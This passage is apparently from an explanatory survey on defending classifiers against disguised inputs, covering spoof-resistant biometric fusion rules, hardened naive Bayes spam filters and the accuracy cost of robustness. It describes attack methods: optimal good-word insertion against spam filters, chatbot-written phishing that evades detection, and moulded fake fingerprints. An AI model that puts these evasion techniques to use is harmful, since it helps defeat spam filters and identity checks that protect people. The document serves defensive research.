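Under the Extended LLR, 1/Λ′ for the impostor is 0.5/50 + 0.25/0.05 + 0.25/1,000 = 0.01 + 5 + 0.00025 ≈ 5.01, so Λ′ is 0.20. Nearly all of the sum comes from the middle term, which represents impostors who have faked only the face. For the genuine user, the sum is 0.5/36 + 0.25/6 + 0.25/6 ≈ 0.097, so Λ′ is 10.3. The genuine user now scores higher than the impostor, and a threshold of 1 separates them.

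A better fake face would not help the impostor, because Λ′ can't exceed the fingerprint ratio divided by π₁, which is 0.2 here.

The order can change even if the designer expects few attacks. With the 2009 weights, under which only 0.6% of impostors succeed in faking anything, the impostor gets 10.0 and the genuine user 34.3. Ordinary impostors almost never have a face ratio of 1,000, so when that ratio appears with a poor fingerprint, a fake face is a likely explanation even if fakes are rare.

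### A genuine user with one bad reading

An honest customer whose face matches very well but whose finger is wet or badly placed might get the same ratios as the impostor, 1,000 and 0.05. The Extended LLR also gives this customer 0.20 and, with a threshold of 1, rejects them, although the plain rule would have accepted them. The two scores don't distinguish the customer from the impostor, so no fusion rule that uses only those scores can treat them differently.

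The rule can still weigh how often each case occurs. If a fake face scores exactly like a real one, the face score is equally probable for an honest user and an attacker, so only the fingerprint score helps distinguish them. A fingerprint ratio of 0.05 means the score is 20 times as common among people presenting the wrong finger as among people presenting the right one. Rejecting the claim is reasonable if face spoofing is common, but if it is very rare, most people rejected for this reason will be honest.

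In the earlier bell-curve example, an impostor with a perfect fake fingerprint differs from a genuine user only in the face score. To limit such impostors to a 10% success rate, any fusion rule would have to reject at least 24% of genuine users.

Additional measurements, such as the quality of each sample, could help. The original version of the Extended LLR uses a quality rating to compare each score with those that genuine users and impostors get from samples of similar quality. A low score from a smudged print is then weaker evidence against the customer than a low score from a clear one. Ling and colleagues found that when they added poor-quality samples to their tests, the FRR rose less for fusion methods that used quality ratings than for those that didn't.

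But an attacker could exploit this leniency by presenting a smudged finger on purpose. The smudge might raise the fingerprint ratio to 1, meaning that the print is no evidence either way. With the hand-set weights, a face ratio of 1,000 would then give a Λ′ of about 4, which is above a threshold of 1.

### What happened in the tests

Ling and colleagues tested the rule on fingerprints and faces from two public collections. Because the collections cover different people, the researchers paired each set of fingerprints with a randomly chosen face to create virtual users. They fitted the rules to 40 of these users, tested them on another 60, and averaged the results over ten random pairings. They set each rule's threshold for a FAR of 0.1% without spoofing. Then they simulated an impostor with a perfect fake face by combining a genuine face sample with the wrong person's fingerprint.

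The plain LLR accepted this impostor 42.99% of the time and the Extended LLR 4.33% of the time. The plain LLR here was the Extended LLR with r set to zero, so the attack model accounts for the whole difference. A third method, which used fuzzy logic to turn verbal rules of thumb into a fused score, accepted the impostor 4.71% of the time. Ling and colleagues judged this third method the best overall and concluded that accuracy trades off against robustness to spoofing. They repeated the comparison on NIST's scores, with fake faces and then with fake fingerprints, and again found the Extended LLR more robust than the plain LLR.

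In his thesis three years later, Akhtar found that the same rule helped much less. He used the same values of r, c₁ and c₂, but not the quality ratings. He also used virtual users, and simulated perfect fakes by drawing their scores from genuine users' scores. The table shows average results over 25 runs for two collections of faces and fingerprints, with thresholds set for a FAR of 0.1%.

| Collection | Rule | Genuine users rejected | Perfect fake faces accepted | Perfect fake fingerprints accepted |
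|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Plain LLR | 8.9% | 0.17% | 92.4% |
| First | Extended LLR | 9.5% | 0.19% | 91.0% |
| Second | Plain LLR | 4.6% | 0.13% | 94.0% |
| Second | Extended LLR | 8.3% | 0.17% | 85.0% |

The only sizeable improvement is for fake fingerprints in the second collection, and it varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 16 percentage points) that it may not mean much. At a FAR of 1%, the two rules were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on all three measures.

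Akhtar blames the rule's disappointing performance on its assumption that fakes are perfect. That could explain his results with fabricated fakes, but not the results in this table, where the fakes are perfect by construction.

A more likely reason is that the face matcher contributed very little. A perfect fake face hardly improved an impostor's chances under the plain rule, which suggests that the fused score depended almost entirely on the fingerprint. Once the impostor had faked the fingerprint, any rule had little evidence left to use. In the 2009 test the impostor faked an influential trait, but the fingerprint matcher could still detect the attempt.

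The settings probably contributed too. With π₂ at only 0.13%, the Extended LLR lets a fake fingerprint largely compensate for a mediocre face. An impostor with a face ratio of 0.5 and a near-perfect fingerprint can still get a Λ′ of about 300. For comparison, the plain rule's threshold in the bell-curve example corresponds to a ratio of 46. The 2009 settings gave fake fingerprints a third of the weight of fake faces because fingerprints seemed harder to fake. On the NIST scores, however, a successful fake fingerprint does far more damage than a successful fake face.

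### Choosing r and c

As with the attack prior π, a designer has no examples for estimating r, c₁ and c₂. Ling and colleagues set the security levels by hand, using general knowledge of the two traits. Akhtar points out that a designer can't tune the values on held-out data either.

Rodrigues and Govindaraju note in *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks* that designers had either rated a matcher's security subjectively, as low, medium or high, or measured its error rates with spoofed samples. Measuring error rates this way requires the fakes that simulation was meant to make unnecessary. They instead propose a measure based on information theory that accounts for how long a trait takes to spoof and how much discriminative information is lost.

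### The Uniform LLR

The Extended LLR also needs an assumption about the scores of successful fakes. The Uniform LLR, which Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2011, has the same four-part impostor model but uses the uniform attack component for each faked trait. For scores that run from 0 to 1, the density of fake scores is then 1 everywhere. Let g₁ and g₂ be the densities of genuine users' scores at the observed face and fingerprint scores. The new ratio is then

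1/Λ′ = π₀/(Λ₁Λ₂) + π₁/(g₁Λ₂) + π₂/(g₂Λ₁) + π₁₂/(g₁g₂)

The Uniform LLR differs from the Extended LLR only in dividing by g₁ and g₂. This division gives less weight to the possibility of a fake where genuine scores are common (g above 1) and more weight where they are rare (g below 1).

In the earlier example, suppose the fake face's score falls where genuine scores are dense, with g₁ = 4, and the score of the impostor's own finger falls where they are sparse, with g₂ = 0.1. With the hand-set weights, the term for a fake face shrinks from 5 to 1.25, and the impostor's Λ′ rises from 0.20 to 0.79. If both densities are 1.5 for the genuine user, that user's Λ′ is 14.4. The Uniform LLR still ranks the genuine user above the impostor, reversing the plain rule's order, but the impostor's Λ′ is now only a little below a threshold of 1.

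The Extended LLR has the advantage if fakes are perfect, because it concentrates the whole attack component on scores that genuine users typically get. The Uniform LLR lacks that advantage but covers a wider range of attacks, because it spreads the component over the whole score range, including the scores between typical impostors and typical genuine users, where a mediocre fake might land.

The two rules can behave very similarly in practice. Biggio and colleagues compared them in 2016 with the hand-set weights, at thresholds that rejected 2% of genuine users. Against simulated fakes that were good but not perfect, the Extended LLR accepted 47% of fake fingerprints and the Uniform LLR 46%, and both accepted 55% of fake faces. Neither did better than the plain LLR against these fakes. Without spoofing, the Extended LLR accepted 0.4% of impostors and the Uniform LLR 0.1%.

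## How does this work in a naive Bayes spam filter?

A spam filter combines evidence from thousands of words, compared with the two or three scores in a biometric system, and the sender can change any of those words. The designer picks a vocabulary, and for each word the filter records a 1 if the email contains it and a 0 if not, ignoring word order and repetition. Biggio and colleagues list SpamAssassin, Bogofilter and SpamBayes among the real filters that include a text classifier of this kind.

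Let a be the share of legitimate mail that contains a certain word and b the share of spam that contains it. In a naive Bayes filter, the word adds ln(a/b) to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio if it is present and ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) if it is absent. A spammer cares about the difference between the two, because that is how far the score moves when the word goes in:

w = ln(a/b) − ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

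A spammer benefits from inserting words with a positive w, called good words, and from obfuscating words with a negative w, called bad words. The filter's score is a constant plus the sum of w over all the words present, so naive Bayes is a linear filter, like logistic regression.

### The strongest attack on a linear filter

Suppose a spammer knows every weight and can change at most n words. Writing x for the original message and x′ for the altered one, the spammer's problem is to

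maximise Σ wᵢx′ᵢ, subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n

In a linear filter, each change moves the score by the same amount whatever else the spammer changes. The best attack with n changes therefore uses the n with the largest individual gains, so the simulation described earlier could choose changes in order of the size of their weights, ignoring sign. In the three-word filter from the first section, the weights are −2.20 for "free", −2.54 for "prize" and +2.54 for "meeting". Adding "meeting" and misspelling "prize", as in that example, were therefore the best two changes available.

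A larger vocabulary gives the spammer more words to choose from. In the test described earlier, which Biggio and colleagues ran on the public TREC 2007 email collection, 30 to 50 changes got every spam message past all the filters. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because after the attack the filters caught no spam at any threshold that blocked up to 10% of legitimate mail.

Real spammers rarely know the filter's weights. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) estimated how well they could do by guessing which words to add. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and set both to block 10% of legitimate mail. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Adding the most common English words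 helped, but it took roughly 900 or more to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes. Words that were frequent in Reuters news articles but rare in a public archive of spam worked best, and about 112 of them were enough. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only 29 words.

Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, but it relied more heavily on a few words. Its best good word supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. A spammer who found the right words therefore needed fewer of them to get past logistic regression.

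### One word, before and after

The simplest way to harden naive Bayes is to add simulated spam to the training mail and recount the words. If "meeting" appears in 40% of legitimate mail and 2% of spam, its presence adds ln(0.40/0.02) ≈ 3.0 to the log-odds that a message is legitimate. Its absence adds ln(0.60/0.98) ≈ −0.49, which slightly favours spam.

Suppose the designer inserts "meeting" into half of the training spam. The word still appears in 2% of the other half, so its rate in training spam rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 51%. Its presence now adds ln(0.40/0.51), or −0.24, and its absence adds ln(0.60/0.49), or 0.20, so both signs have switched.

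| Share of training spam with the word inserted | Spam rate of "meeting" | Score if present | Score if absent | Effect of adding the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | +3.00 | −0.49 | +3.49 |
| 10% | 11.8% | +1.22 | −0.39 | +1.61 |
| 25% | 26.5% | +0.41 | −0.20 | +0.61 |
| 50% | 51% | −0.24 | +0.20 | −0.45 |

Even a small attack prior removes much of what a spammer gains by adding "meeting", because the word was so rare in spam to begin with. At a prior of about 39%, the word is equally common in both classes and doesn't affect the classification. At higher priors, the word is evidence of spam, so adding it makes a message more likely to be caught.

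A spammer can respond by using another word. Naive Bayes estimates each word's weight from that word's counts alone, so hardening the filter against one word doesn't change the weights of the others. If "agenda" is as common in each class as "meeting", adding it still raises the score by 3.49.

A designer can instead simulate a spammer who picks words at random from a long list. Suppose the list has 1,000 words and the designer inserts 50 of them into each message in half of the training spam. Each word is then added to only 2.5% of the spam, but that can be enough to lower the word's score substantially. A word found in 5% of legitimate mail and 0.1% of spam starts with a score of 3.91 when present, and the simulation cuts this to 0.65. This works only for words on the list.

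Pooling helps much less against obfuscation. Suppose "prize" appears in 5% of legitimate mail and 40% of spam, and the designer removes it from half of the training spam to imitate misspelling. The word's absence used to move a message 0.46 towards legitimate and now moves it 0.17, so a spammer who hides the word loses only 0.29 compared with before. More simulation can't reduce the score much further, because 95% of legitimate mail also lacks "prize", so its absence can never be strong evidence of spam.

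For obfuscation, changing the features makes more sense. If "pr1ze" is in the vocabulary and appears in training spam, it becomes a bad word too, at least until spammers think of another spelling. Biggio and colleagues mention inexact string matching, which lets a filter recognise a word despite small changes to its spelling.

### Tests of pooled training

Pooled training works very well when attackers keep using the words that the designer simulated. Lowd and Meek added words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message until it got through the filter or they had added 100 words. They then retrained their filters on the original and modified mail together, with extra copies of the modified messages to give them more weight.

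Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam when the messages included words from the most effective list. After retraining, it blocked slightly more spam than it had before the attack, whether or not the spam contained the added words. Logistic regression, which had blocked more than 99% less spam under attack, recovered almost completely. But the attacked messages in the retraining set and the final test used the same word list, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if spammers found new words.

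Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, ran a similar test with more filters and more attack strengths, using 36,674 emails from an earlier TREC collection. They ranked words by how much more frequent they were in legitimate mail than in spam, kept the top 1,000, and added random selections from that list to half of the spam. They trained each filter on one batch of mail and tested it on the next batch in time, setting the threshold so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam.

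Trained without simulated attacks, naive Bayes caught 98.4% of the spam in unaltered test mail. Adding 500 good words to half of the spam reduced this to 50.0%. The other half was unchanged, so the filter must have missed nearly every message with the added words.

Adding 10 good words to half of the training spam raised the catch rate under this attack by about a third. With 30 words added, good words in a spam test message began to make the filters more likely to catch it, which is the same change of sign as in the "meeting" example, but on real mail.

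Jorgensen and colleagues also tested the extreme case, in which every spam message in training and testing contained every good word that the filter used. Training on the attack fully restored the performance of every filter except naive Bayes. Naive Bayes probably failed because their version was multinomial, which scores only the words a message contains. A filter that also scored absent words could have learned that a message missing any of the good words was almost certainly legitimate.

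They warn that these results depend on the same good words appearing in both sets of mail, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

### A separate model for attacked spam

Pooling treats the simulated messages as ordinary spam with unusual word counts. The result is still a naive Bayes model with one weight per word, so the strongest attack still consists of sorting the weights and working down the list. The design that Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2011 keeps the two kinds of spam apart. For naive Bayes, with bᵢ(xᵢ) as the probability of finding word i in the state xᵢ (present or absent) in ordinary spam and qᵢ(xᵢ) as the same probability in attacked spam, the spam model becomes

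p′(x | M) = (1 − π) Π bᵢ(xᵢ) + π Π qᵢ(xᵢ)

Words are independent within each part of the mixture, but not in the mixture as a whole. A message that contains one inserted word is more likely to come from the attacked part, and so more likely to contain others. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore no longer a sum of word weights.

Suppose again that "meeting" and "agenda" each appear in 40% of legitimate mail and 2% of ordinary spam, and that the designer simulates a spammer who always adds both words and sets π = 0.5. The table gives the likelihood ratio from these two words, with values above 1 favouring legitimate mail.

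| Message contains | No simulated attack | Pooled | Separate component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 400 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| "meeting" only | 12.2 | 0.96 | 24.5 |
| Neither | 0.37 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The pooled filter has learned that each word appears in 51% of spam, but not that the words appear together. It therefore treats the absence of both words as weak evidence that a message is legitimate, although 96% of ordinary spam contains neither. Using a separate component avoids that mistake and also gives a higher spam probability when both words appear. If only one appears, it counts fully as evidence that the message is legitimate, since the simulated spammer would have added both. This helps the many legitimate emails that mention a meeting but no agenda.

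The separate component also helps a spammer who adds only "meeting". That message gets a ratio of 24.5, twice what the unhardened filter would have given it, while the pooled filter would have treated the word as nearly neutral. The separate component is more precise because it relies on more of the simulation's details, so a designer who isn't sure of those details should make the simulation vary. If the simulated spammer adds each word independently with probability 0.7, the ratio for "meeting" alone drops from 24.5 to 2.1. The ratio for both words rises from 0.32 to 0.64, which still favours spam.

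A uniform attack component, which avoids such detailed guesses, works much better for matching scores than for text. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 words, each of which appears in 3% of spam. A typical message contains 30 of them and has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵⁹ under the ordinary spam model. Adding 50 more words lowers this to about 10⁻¹³⁴. A uniform component gives every combination of words a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so it has no practical effect on either message. To be useful in this kind of filter, the attack component has to concentrate on messages that spammers might plausibly send.

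There is much less evidence for the separate component than for pooling. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues called their 2011 test results encouraging but preliminary. The tests by Lowd and Meek and by Jorgensen and colleagues support training on simulated attacks in general, but they don't show whether modelling the attacks separately is worth the extra effort.

### Defences that don't need a list of words

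Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a filter that could resist good words without having seen them in training spam. Their approach, multiple-instance learning, splits each email into parts and calls the email spam if any part is spam. The probability that an email is legitimate is the product of the probabilities that each part is legitimate, so a part that looks legitimate can't offset one that looks like spam. Similarly, the mixture model accepts a message only if it looks more like legitimate email than like either ordinary or attacked spam.

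How well the filter resists the attack depends heavily on how it splits the email. The best method tested sorted the words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and neutral ones. Any good words that a spammer adds then mostly end up in a separate part, where they can't dilute the bad words. With clean training mail, this filter caught 96.3% of spam before the attack and 92.7% after the spammer added 500 good words to half of the spam. Cutting each email in half was much less effective: the catch rate fell from 97.2% to 67.3% when the spammer put the good words at the end of the message, and to 50.6% when they were scattered through it.

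Jorgensen and colleagues tested a logistic regression filter that ignored good words altogether. The attack had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72.3% of spam, because good words are useful evidence that a message is legitimate. The best splitting method still used good words, so it remained somewhat vulnerable. When the spammer added every good word in the filter's vocabulary to every message, the method caught 74.3% of spam, and a fair share of what it flagged was legitimate. The standard filters caught less than 6%. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all their filters defeated for practical purposes at that point.

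Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading a linear filter's weights more evenly, so that a spammer has to change more words to move the score by the same amount. One of their methods trains several filters on random subsets of the vocabulary and averages the weights. Strong words are missing from some subsets, so weaker words can gain weight. The designer doesn't have to predict which words spammers will use, but the filter may become less accurate on ordinary mail because it relies less on the most informative words.

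Neither method uses knowledge of a particular attack. A designer who has good reason to expect certain words will probably do better by simulating them, and could combine the approaches. However, the benefits don't necessarily add up. In the tests by Jorgensen and colleagues, adding 10 good words to the training spam slightly reduced the catch rate of the best splitting method under the heaviest attack.

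### How spam filters fare now

Word attacks still work on traditional filters. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reviews recent experiments in which adding a single well-chosen word significantly reduced a naive Bayes filter's accuracy. In another experiment it cites, obfuscation had little effect on naive Bayes and support vector machines, while adding or substituting words did serious damage. A designer with limited time should therefore probably simulate good-word attacks first.

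More complex filters are also vulnerable. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe an attack that cut a deep-learning classifier's accuracy on a well-known email collection from 99% to 40% by making small changes to individual characters. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), which covers text messages, a support vector machine and two classifiers built from decision trees fell below 20% accuracy under every attack tested, whether or not a reader could see the changes. BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of general text before being trained on spam, held up best against visible changes.

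These results are for text classifiers alone. Large email providers also use other evidence, so a message that gets past a classifier in an experiment may still not reach anyone's inbox. According to Hotoğlu and colleagues, Google applies hundreds of rules to incoming mail, and Gmail reportedly blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

The biggest change since 2011 is that spammers no longer have to edit an existing spam message. Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a language model could turn a list of good words into plausible sentences, and current models can write the whole email. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an experiment in which a filter's accuracy dropped from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. In another, phishing emails from ChatGPT and two other chatbots evaded detection in more than 70% of tests.

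When spammers use chatbots to rewrite their messages, almost any word may change, so an attack component built from ordinary spam plus a few inserted words describes the results poorly. The designer can use chatbots too, to write simulated spam, and estimate the attack component from that. The designer then no longer has to guess individual words, but still has to guess which models and instructions spammers will use.

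## What does the defence cost when no attack comes?

A hardened classifier usually makes more mistakes than the plain version on items that nobody has disguised. The number of extra mistakes depends largely on the attack prior.

### Why a cost is expected

If the designer knows the clean distributions exactly, the Neyman-Pearson lemma guarantees that a threshold on the plain likelihood ratio gives the lowest possible FAR at any given FRR. A hardened rule can equal it on clean data but can't beat it. The two rules perform equally if they accept the same items, which can happen when the assumed disguise is perfect and the ranking of items doesn't change.

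A hardened rule that ranks scores differently from the plain rule may have to accept weaker evidence in place of stronger. Suppose it stops accepting a group of scores that 1% of genuine users get and that have a plain ratio of 50, meaning that genuine users get them 50 times as often as ordinary impostors do. To keep the FRR the same, it starts accepting another group that 1% of genuine users get, but with a ratio of 5. Dropping the first group lowers the FAR by 0.02 percentage points, and accepting the second raises it by 0.2 points. The plain rule already accepts the scores with the highest ratios, so every such exchange replaces a higher ratio with a lower one. If the two ratios are close, the FAR rises only slightly.

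Training with the simulated attack at π = 0.5 also lowers the three-word spam filter's accuracy on clean mail from 79.3% to 78.2%, because the filter blocks an extra 3.8% of legitimate mail but only an extra 1.5% of ordinary spam. However, it now catches the half of the disguised spam that contains "free".

### How the attack prior sets the exchange

The earlier bell-curve example, in which the fingerprint matcher is much better than the face matcher, shows how the defence loses more accuracy when there is no attack as the attack prior π increases. Suppose the designer expects perfect fake fingerprints and no fake faces, and is right about what the fakes look like. The table gives the results for different values of π, with the threshold adjusted each time so that the system accepts 92% of genuine users.

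| Attack prior π | Ordinary impostors accepted (FAR) | Fake fingerprints accepted (SFAR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain rule) | 0.10% | 69% |
| 1% | 0.17% | 38% |
| 10% | 0.43% | 30% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 28% |
| 100% | 27% | 27% |

Setting π to 1% cuts the success rate of fakes by almost half and lets in only seven more ordinary impostors per 10,000. But raising π from 10% to 50% nearly triples the FAR and lowers the SFAR by only two points. At 100%, the rule makes no use of the fingerprint and relies on the weaker matcher alone, even against impostors who have faked nothing.

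No setting gets the SFAR below 27% without rejecting more genuine users. A designer who keeps raising π will therefore reject more and more of them while stopping almost no additional attacks.

The defence also did little harm on real scores when no attack came. In the 2016 comparison by Biggio and colleagues, the Uniform and Extended LLR accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of ordinary impostors, while the plain LLR accepted 0.0% after rounding.

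Designers of image classifiers can similarly choose what share of training examples to leave unaltered. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varies this share for two neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Doubling the weight on clean images raised the larger network's clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered its accuracy under the strongest attack from 48.3% to 46.6%. The same change improved both figures for the smaller network, from 92.1% to 92.8% on clean images and from 43.5% to 44.9% under attack. Unlike the rules in the table, these networks are not the best possible for their training mixture, so a different mixture can sometimes improve both accuracies.

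### GFAR as a design objective

To choose a point on this exchange, a designer needs a single number to minimise. The GFAR provides one by weighting the acceptance rate for each kind of impostor:

GFAR = π₀ FAR + Σ πₐ SFARₐ, summed over the kinds of attack a

Here π₀ is the share of impostors who fake nothing, and πₐ is the share who use attack a. The designer minimises the GFAR while keeping the FRR at or below a chosen maximum, because without that cap, rejecting everyone would minimise the GFAR.

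If the designer knows the mixture exactly, the best rule is a threshold on Λ′ with the same weights. In practice, the designer compares several imperfect rules. For each one, they set the threshold at the maximum FRR, then measure the FAR on ordinary impostor scores and each SFAR on simulated fakes. They then choose the rule with the lowest weighted sum of FAR and SFARs. They can choose the settings within a rule the same way.

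With the weights that Biggio and colleagues set by hand in 2016, the objective is

GFAR = ½ FAR + ¼ SFAR(face) + ¼ SFAR(fingerprint)

Other designers should choose weights that suit their application and the attacks that matter most to them. A bank, for example, might give spoofing more weight than its expected frequency alone would justify, because someone who goes to the trouble of making a fake finger probably intends to steal more. The result then measures expected harm rather than the share of impostors who get in.

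### A break-even share of attacks

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Two rules reject the same share of genuine users. Rule A has a FAR of 0.1% and an SFAR of 70%, while rule B has a FAR of 1% and an SFAR of 20%. If s is the share of impostors who spoof, the two have the same GFAR when

0.1(1 − s) + 70s = 1(1 − s) + 20s

This gives s = 0.9 / 50.9, or about 1.8%. Rule B is better if more than 1.8% of impostors spoof, even though it accepts ten times as many ordinary impostors. A test without spoofs would show only that Rule B accepts more ordinary impostors.

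| Share of impostors who spoof | Accepted by rule A, per 100,000 impostors | Accepted by rule B, per 100,000 impostors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 450 | 1,095 |
| 5% | 3,595 | 1,950 |
| 20% | 14,080 | 4,800 |

A designer who expects 5% of impostors to spoof will pick rule B. If only 0.5% do, rule B lets in 645 more impostors per 100,000 than rule A would. A designer who expects 0.5% will pick rule A, which lets in 1,645 more per 100,000 than rule B if the true share is 5%. The gap between these two errors is wider at the extremes. Rule B lets in 900 more than rule A if nobody spoofs, and rule A lets in 50,000 more than rule B if everybody does.

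It can therefore make sense to defend against an attack that will probably never come. Suppose the designer is 95% sure that nobody will spoof but sees a 5% chance that half of all impostors will. The expected share of impostors who spoof is then 2.5%, which is above the break-even point. Because the GFAR is linear in this share, the designer can compare the rules using the expected share alone, and rule B is the better choice.

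Other numbers could reverse the asymmetry. If rule B had an SFAR of 69%, it would break even only when 47% of impostors spoofed. A designer may also face a fixed limit on the FAR, perhaps set by a regulator, that rules out B whatever its GFAR.

### Reports of higher accuracy after hardening

Some experiments with Bayesian defences, which infer the likely attack from the attacker's incentives, seem to contradict the argument that hardening has a cost. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* tests one such defence against the attack from the first section, in which a single good word cut a plain naive Bayes filter's accuracy from about 89% to 76%. The hardened filter classified 91.9% of the attacked mail correctly.

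Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same pattern for logistic regression and a small neural network. Before hardening, the two classifiers correctly classified 93.1% and 93.7% of clean mail. After training on equal amounts of clean and attacked mail, they correctly classified 94.6% and 96.0% of attacked mail. Gallego Alcalá suggests that the adversary probably had a regularising effect, meaning that the simulated attacks kept the classifiers from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

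Both comparisons are between a hardened classifier on attacked mail and a plain one on clean mail. Neither includes the hardened classifier's accuracy on clean mail, which is needed to measure how much accuracy the defence loses when there is no attack.

Predictable attacks can make spam easier to recognise, as the three-word filter shows. Suppose every spammer adds "meeting" and misspells "prize", and the designer sets π to 1. The filter then blocks every message that contains "meeting" but not "prize", and is right 81% of the time, compared with 79% for the plain filter on clean mail. But if the spammers stop disguising their messages, the hardened filter's accuracy drops to 33%, because it still uses the disguise to identify spam.

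The 2018 paper explains part of its result in a similar way. The simulated spammers almost never left a message unchanged, so the filter learned to treat unaltered spam as unlikely. As a result, it blocked fewer legitimate emails that happened to look like ordinary spam, about 2% compared with roughly 7% for the plain filter. Treating unaltered spam as unlikely helps while the spammers keep attacking, but it could become a weakness if they stop.

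Regularisation could still improve accuracy on clean data. The optimality argument assumes that the plain ratio uses the true distributions, but a real filter uses estimates. Suppose 1% of spam contains a certain word and the designer has 100 spam messages to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. A filter that then estimates the word's probability in spam as zero will treat the word as proof that a message is legitimate, whatever else the message says. Inserting the word into a few training spam messages corrects the mistake, even if no spammer ever adds it to evade the filter.

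Ordinary smoothing, which adds a small number to every count, fixes the same problem without simulating any attack. A fair test would therefore compare the hardened filter with a well-smoothed plain one. More training data should also shrink this kind of gain, but a gain from correcting a false assumption, such as the independence of words, could last however much data there is.

Lowd and Meek found that naive Bayes did slightly better on unaltered spam after retraining. This is the best evidence of a gain on clean data in a spam filter, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement better smoothing would have achieved.

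### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Recent theory suggests that the accuracy a defence loses when no attack comes depends on the data and the attack it defends against. Most of this theory concerns attackers who can move any item a limited distance, which differs from adding an attack component to one class. It still distinguishes accuracy lost to robustness from accuracy lost to poor estimates.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an exact answer for the case where two classes follow bell curves of equal width, centred on μ and −μ, and the attacker can move an item by a distance of up to ε. If the classes are equally common and ε is smaller than the distance from μ to the midpoint between the classes, the best clean rule is also the best robust rule, so robustness does not raise the clean error. If one class is more common, the robust rule has the same direction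 but a different threshold. For example, suppose there is a single feature, the class centres are at 2 and −2, the standard deviation is 1, and the attacker can move items by up to 1. If a tenth of the items belong to the upper class, the best clean threshold is 0.55 and the best robust one is 1.10. Using the robust threshold raises the clean error from 1.2% to 1.9%.

More data doesn't always remove the conflict. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that in its setting, where a model learns each new task from a few examples, the trade-off persists even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples of each. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how quickly a classifier's error approaches the best possible level as the training data grow. It finds a range of attack sizes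 where no classifier can have both the fastest guaranteed improvement on clean data and the fastest under attack. These guarantees cover the worst case in a large family of problems, so a particular problem may be easier.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) show in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that if the classifier is flexible enough, the boundary of a robust rule stays close to that of the best clean rule. The distance between them grows at most in proportion to the attack size ε, or to its square root if the clean boundary is less regular. This limits how far the defence shifts the boundary, but the number of extra errors also depends on how many items lie near it.

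In practice, image classifiers trained on simulated attacks have been considerably less accurate than ordinary ones on images that haven't been attacked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 such classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy on these clean images ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks. Only two of the 186 did better than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points, and Bunzel compared one of those two with a similar design because no figure for the exact design was available.

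One explanation for the lost accuracy, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises from earlier work, is that some features help classify clean images but are easy for an attacker to change. Similarly, words typical of legitimate email help a spam filter, but spammers can easily add them. Extra unlabelled data can improve the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness for image classifiers, and a biometric designer might do the same by adding a sensor that is hard to fool.

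## What happens when real attacks differ from the simulated ones?

The Extended LLR assumes that a successful fake scores exactly like the real trait. The spoofing tests described so far used simulated scores, so researchers had to make actual fakes to find out how well this assumption holds.

### Tests with real fakes

In 2011, a group at the University of Cagliari, including Biggio and Akhtar, began testing fusion rules against fake fingerprints and faces. To copy a finger, they had its owner press it into a plasticine-like mould, then filled the mould with silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate. Attackers would rarely get this much help, so these copies should be better than most attackers could make. For one set of fake faces, the group held up a laptop showing a photo taken under much the same conditions as a login attempt. For another, they used personal photos that 25 users had supplied,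 similar to those an attacker might find on a social network.

Akhtar compared how often the system accepted these fakes with how often it would have accepted perfect copies. The table gives the results at a FAR of 1%. The face results use a rule that adds the two scores, because the plain LLR gave the face so little weight that it accepted even a perfect fake face only 1.4% of the time.

| Fake | Fusion rule | Real fakes accepted | Perfect copies accepted |
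|---|---|---|---|
| Latex fingerprint | Plain LLR | 65% | 95% |
| Silicone fingerprint | Plain LLR | 21% | 97% |
| Laptop photo | Sum | 16% | 20% |
| Personal photo | Sum | 1.7% | 21% |

The perfect-copy assumption is nearly right for the laptop photos and badly wrong for the silicone fingerprints and personal photos. According to Akhtar, a moulded fingerprint doesn't reproduce every detail that the matcher compares, whereas showing a photo on a screen adds no flaws that affect a face matcher. Personal photos match less closely because they differ from the stored image in lighting, pose and age.

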